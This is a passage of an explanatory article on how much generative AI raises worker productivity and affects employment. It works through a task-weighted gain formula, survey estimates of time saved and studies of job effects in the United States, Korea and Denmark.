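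gain in output = sum over all tasks of *ω_t* × *a_t* × *g_t*

For example, suppose an office has three tasks:

| Task | Share of work | Adoption rate | Gain per use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 50% | 40% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Answering customers | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Repairing equipment | 20% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The office's output rises by 4.6%. AI could help most with repairs, but it contributes nothing there because nobody uses it for them.

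The survey measures task shares and adoption rates, but not the gain for each task. Bick and colleagues suggest estimating the gains from reported time savings, experiments or exposure scores.

The formula adds tasks together, so it leaves out bottlenecks. If every report needs approval from a manager who is already busy, faster writing may only lengthen the queue. The formula also doesn't subtract what the office pays for AI.

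### A rough estimate of the gain per task

The formula also gives the average gain in AI-assisted work when the total gain is known. In the office, AI assists with 26% of the work (20% from reports and 6% from customers). Dividing the total gain of 4.6% by 26% gives an average gain of about 18%.

For the United States, AI assists with roughly one worker-task pair in five, and workers report saving 2.2% of all hours. Dividing 2.2% by 20% gives an average gain of about 11% per assisted task. This is a rough calculation, not a result from Bick and colleagues, and it depends on several assumptions:

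- All tasks take equally long. If AI-assisted tasks took up 30% of working time instead of 20%, the gain would be about 7%.
- All the savings come from regular use of AI on the listed tasks. Workers estimate savings for their whole job, so any savings on other tasks make the 11% too high.
- Workers estimate their savings correctly.
- Saved time turns into extra output of the same quality.
- Adoption in May 2026 matched the average of the study's four waves. Using the average time saving for those waves, 2.0%, gives a gain of 10%.

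The one-in-five figure is approximate. If the true share of assisted pairs is between 15% and 25%, the gain is between 9% and 14%.

AI can be more than slightly useful when people use it, even with an average of 11%. Workers spent 6.3% of their hours using AI in May, so each hour of use saved about 20 minutes. But if all tasks take the same amount of time, people use AI for only about a third of the time they spend on an assisted task.

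The estimate is far below the doubling of productivity that Eloundou and colleagues used as their standard for exposure. If AI doubled productivity in every task it now assists, output would rise by 20%.

Chat records alone can't provide a similar national estimate, because they don't show how much work people do without AI. Bick and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by Tamkin and McCrory that used the content of Claude conversations to estimate productivity gains. To calculate a gain for the whole economy, Tamkin and McCrory had to assume that everyone uses AI for the tasks it suits.

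### How much time do workers say they save?

Bick and colleagues calculate total time savings from users' estimates of how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. Their figure rose from 1.4% of all work hours in November 2024 to 2.2% in May 2026. The Harvard University tracker's estimate for August was 2.1%. People who don't use AI count as saving no time.

The FRED Blog attributes the rise in time saved to a growing number of users and to heavier use by existing ones. But savings per user have barely changed. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that users saved 5.4% of their hours in late 2024, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. In May 2026, 39.2% of workers had used AI in the previous week, so savings of 2.2% across all workers equal about 5.5% per user. Almost all of the growth therefore came from additional users, although AI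 models improved a great deal over those 18 months. If newer users saved less and lowered the average, experienced users may still have saved more than before.

Frequent AI users report saving more time. According to the St. Louis Fed, a third of daily users saved at least four hours a week, compared with about one in ten of those who used it on only one day.

The survey's answer options range from less than one extra hour to more than four, so someone who saved ten hours gives the same answer as someone who saved five, and someone whom AI slowed down cannot report it.

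Time savings also aren't the same as productivity gains. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) estimated that the savings in November 2024 implied a 1.1% productivity gain for the whole workforce. This is lower than the 1.4% of hours saved, perhaps because output also depends on buildings and machines, which don't work faster when employees use a chatbot. The same ratio would give a gain of about 1.7% for May 2026.

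Northeastern University's survey, which included 20,275 workers, suggests that a small group gets most of the benefit. Lazer and colleagues found that 33% of workers save at least an hour a week with AI. Only 9% save eight hours or more, but they account for more than half of all the hours saved.

These results imply larger total savings than the RPS does. The 8% of workers who save at least eight hours a week account for half of all hours saved, so the average across all workers must be at least 1.3 hours, or about 3.2% of a 40-hour week. The RPS may miss some savings because its highest answer option is "more than four hours". But both surveys use online panels that people choose to join, and some people who say AI saves them a full working day every week may be exaggerating.

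Time savings also differ by education. In the Northeastern survey, 59% of workers with a graduate degree save at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of high school graduates. Most of this gap exists because workers with a graduate degree are more likely to use AI at all. Among people who use it at least monthly, about 80% of those with a graduate degree and 67% of high school graduates save that much.

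Census Bureau data show smaller savings for a typical user. In August 2026, CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reported that about 55% of workers use AI on the job and that about a third of them save one to two hours. In the Census Bureau's own headline, the one-third figure covers only people who had used AI in the previous week. If the savings are also weekly, they are slightly below the RPS average of 2.2 hours per user.

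### Does saved time become output?

A worker who finishes early can do more work or take a longer break. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) tried to find out which is more common. They surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the time each task took and how much the worker now produced, counting output before AI as 100.

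People who had used AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged across all workers. About half of users saved almost nothing, while a few saved more than 20%. But time saved had almost no correlation with change in output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly take the gains as leisure on the job.

The low correlation alone doesn't prove this. Suppose AI lets two people write reports twice as fast. One writes the same number in half the time, and the other writes twice as many in the same time. Both have become twice as productive, but neither has both saved time and produced more. Time savings and output could therefore be unrelated, or negatively related, in a workplace where AI is very useful.

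The answers about output may also be unreliable. More than a third of users said they produced less than before AI, and 40% of this group said this was partly because they were unfamiliar with the technology. Workers who saved time tended to be more satisfied with their jobs even when their output hadn't changed, which is better evidence for the leisure explanation.

Evidence from other countries suggests the opposite. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spend the time they save on other job tasks. Some of that work may not show up as higher output in the task that AI sped up.

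American employers also seem to expect more work where AI is common. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI said their employer now expects more work, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Demanding employers may be quicker to introduce AI, so this difference doesn't show that AI raised their expectations.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 company executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. This is consistent with the workers' estimates, because a gain of 1% or 2% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in a firm's business.

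### Four ways the gains could grow

Bick and colleagues identify four ways in which the total productivity gain could increase. The invented office, with its initial gain of 4.6%, shows how each one works:

| Channel | What changes in the office | New total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Adoption for reports rises from 40% to 60% | 6.6% |
| Lower barriers | Adoption for repairs rises from zero to 20% | 5.8% |
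| Better AI | The gain from using AI for reports doubles to 40% | 8.6% |
| Reallocation of tasks | Reports grow to 60% of the work, and repairs shrink to 10% | 5.4% |

Adoption grows as users learn to apply AI to more of their tasks, and training might speed this up. In the Northeastern survey, 83% of AI users with formal employer training save at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without it. But employers may offer training mainly where AI is already useful.

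Lowering the barriers to using AI would matter most for tasks that AI could help with but that involve confidential information or strict rules. For example, a hospital could install a system that complies with US health privacy law, or a software company could make AI's output easier to audit.

When AI improves, existing users gain more from each use, and some non-users start because the gain is now large enough to justify adopting it. Better AI is the only one of the four channels that could still raise productivity substantially if everyone already used AI for everything.

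Reallocation is the hardest to predict. If AI makes reports cheaper and customers want many more of them, the office will spend more of its time on reports. If customers want no more than before, report writing will take up less of the working day, and slower tasks such as repairs will take up more.

The first two channels could have a limited effect on their own. At a gain of 11% per assisted task, raising the share of AI-assisted work from 20% to 40% would add about 2.2% to output. Even if everyone used AI for every task, output would be only 11% higher than without AI. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people tend to start with the tasks where AI helps them most. Much larger gains would require better AI or a different way of organizing work.

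### What do studies of employment find?

Higher productivity can lead to more jobs or fewer. If AI makes an office 10% more productive, the employer can produce 10% more with the same staff or the same amount with about 9% fewer people. The outcome depends largely on how much more customers want to buy, which the RPS study doesn't measure.

Several other studies do look at employment. *Canaries in the coal mine?* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, examines American workers at different career stages. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published Anthropic's *Labor Market Impacts of AI* in March 2026. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, have tracked changes in the American job market since October 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their Danish survey to government records of pay and hours.

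| Study | How it measures AI | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Exposure scores and records of Claude conversations | Employment of early-career workers has fallen sharply in exposed occupations since 2022 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Exposure scores combined with records of Claude conversations | No systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, but hiring of young workers may have slowed |
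| Yale Budget Lab | Exposure scores and records of Claude conversations | The shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs have stayed fairly steady |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers' answers about their own use and their employer's policies | No effect on average earnings or hours larger than 2% |

The American findings are compatible. According to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*, the Yale and Brookings researchers looked at the overall mix of jobs. If workers in their early twenties make up 5% of an occupation and their employment falls by 10%, total employment in the occupation falls by only 0.5%, too little to change that mix noticeably.

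The Danish study compares the pay of workers who adopted chatbots with that of similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. The estimated effects on pay were close to zero, even for people who used chatbots every day. Adopters were more likely to have changed occupations. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers did, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

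These results cover only 11 occupations and end in December 2024, so they can't show the effects of later, more capable AI systems.

### Do errors in measuring AI use affect these results?

All three American studies use occupation shares that Anthropic derived from Claude conversations. Bick and colleagues think such shares are probably inaccurate, because sorting programs often assign generic requests to the wrong occupation. Their criticism doesn't apply to results that use only exposure scores, although those scores have other problems.

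Random errors tend to hide real effects. Suppose AI reduces employment by 10% in high-use occupations and has no effect in low-use ones. If a study puts a quarter of each group's workers in the wrong group, it will find a fall of 7.5% in the high-use group and 2.5% in the low-use group, a difference of 5 percentage points instead of 10.

Other errors can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none. Claude records contain an unusually large amount of computing work. If technology firms cut jobs because they had hired too many people during the pandemic, a study using these records could wrongly attribute the cuts to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* lists over-hiring, remote work, tariffs and immigration among several possible explanations other than AI for recent changes in employment.

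No published study appears to have replaced the Claude-based shares in this research with the new survey's adoption rates, so it is unknown whether the results would change. Yin and Ogut found that using different chat records can reverse an estimated effect on employment, which suggests that the choice of data could matter.

The closest test comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment had also fallen in exposed occupations. But when they compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't, they found no difference in employment, hiring or departures, including among early-career workers. Employers' own adoption of chatbots therefore doesn't seem to explain the Danish decline.

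AI use by other firms or by customers could still reduce hiring. A marketing agency that never uses AI might hire fewer graduates because its clients now write their own advertisements with ChatGPT. Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't would miss this effect if agencies that use AI lose just as much business.

Replacing exposure scores with actual adoption can also introduce a problem. A company that can't find enough programmers may give AI to the ones it has. High AI use and low employment would then go together, although the shortage caused both. Older exposure scores don't have this weakness, because researchers calculated them before companies made these decisions. Using both measures would therefore be more informative than using either alone.

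### What has the press concluded about jobs?

Potts presented the study in The New Republic as reassuring about jobs for now, but an employer can replace workers with AI even if few of the remaining staff use it. For example, a company could replace half of its customer service team with an automated system. The remaining employees might handle only difficult calls and never use AI, so their adoption rate in the survey would be zero.

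Employers' plans are better evidence of whether jobs will disappear soon. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that most firms in its district, which includes all of Arkansas and most of Missouri, expect AI to change their staffing little or not at all over the next year. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' international survey predict that AI will reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years, while employees predict a 0.5% increase. Both groups expect small changes, though their forecasts could be wrong.

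Reporters have also drawn different conclusions from the same analysis. In August 2025, the St. Louis Fed compared occupations' unemployment with their exposure scores and their AI use in the RPS. Fortune (2025) reported that the country might be seeing early signs of job losses from AI, especially in computing and mathematics. Reason (2025) presented the analysis as part of a "brighter, more nuanced picture" and called its answer tentative and noncausal. Reason's description of the evidence is more accurate, because a link between AI use and unemployment doesn't show that one caused the other.

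A third view, from Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, is that AI affects pay more than the number of jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*). Slok and a colleague published a paper in July 2026 with "observed adoption" in its title. But according to Bick and colleagues, it too uses occupation shares derived from chat records, so it doesn't directly measure how many people in each occupation use AI.
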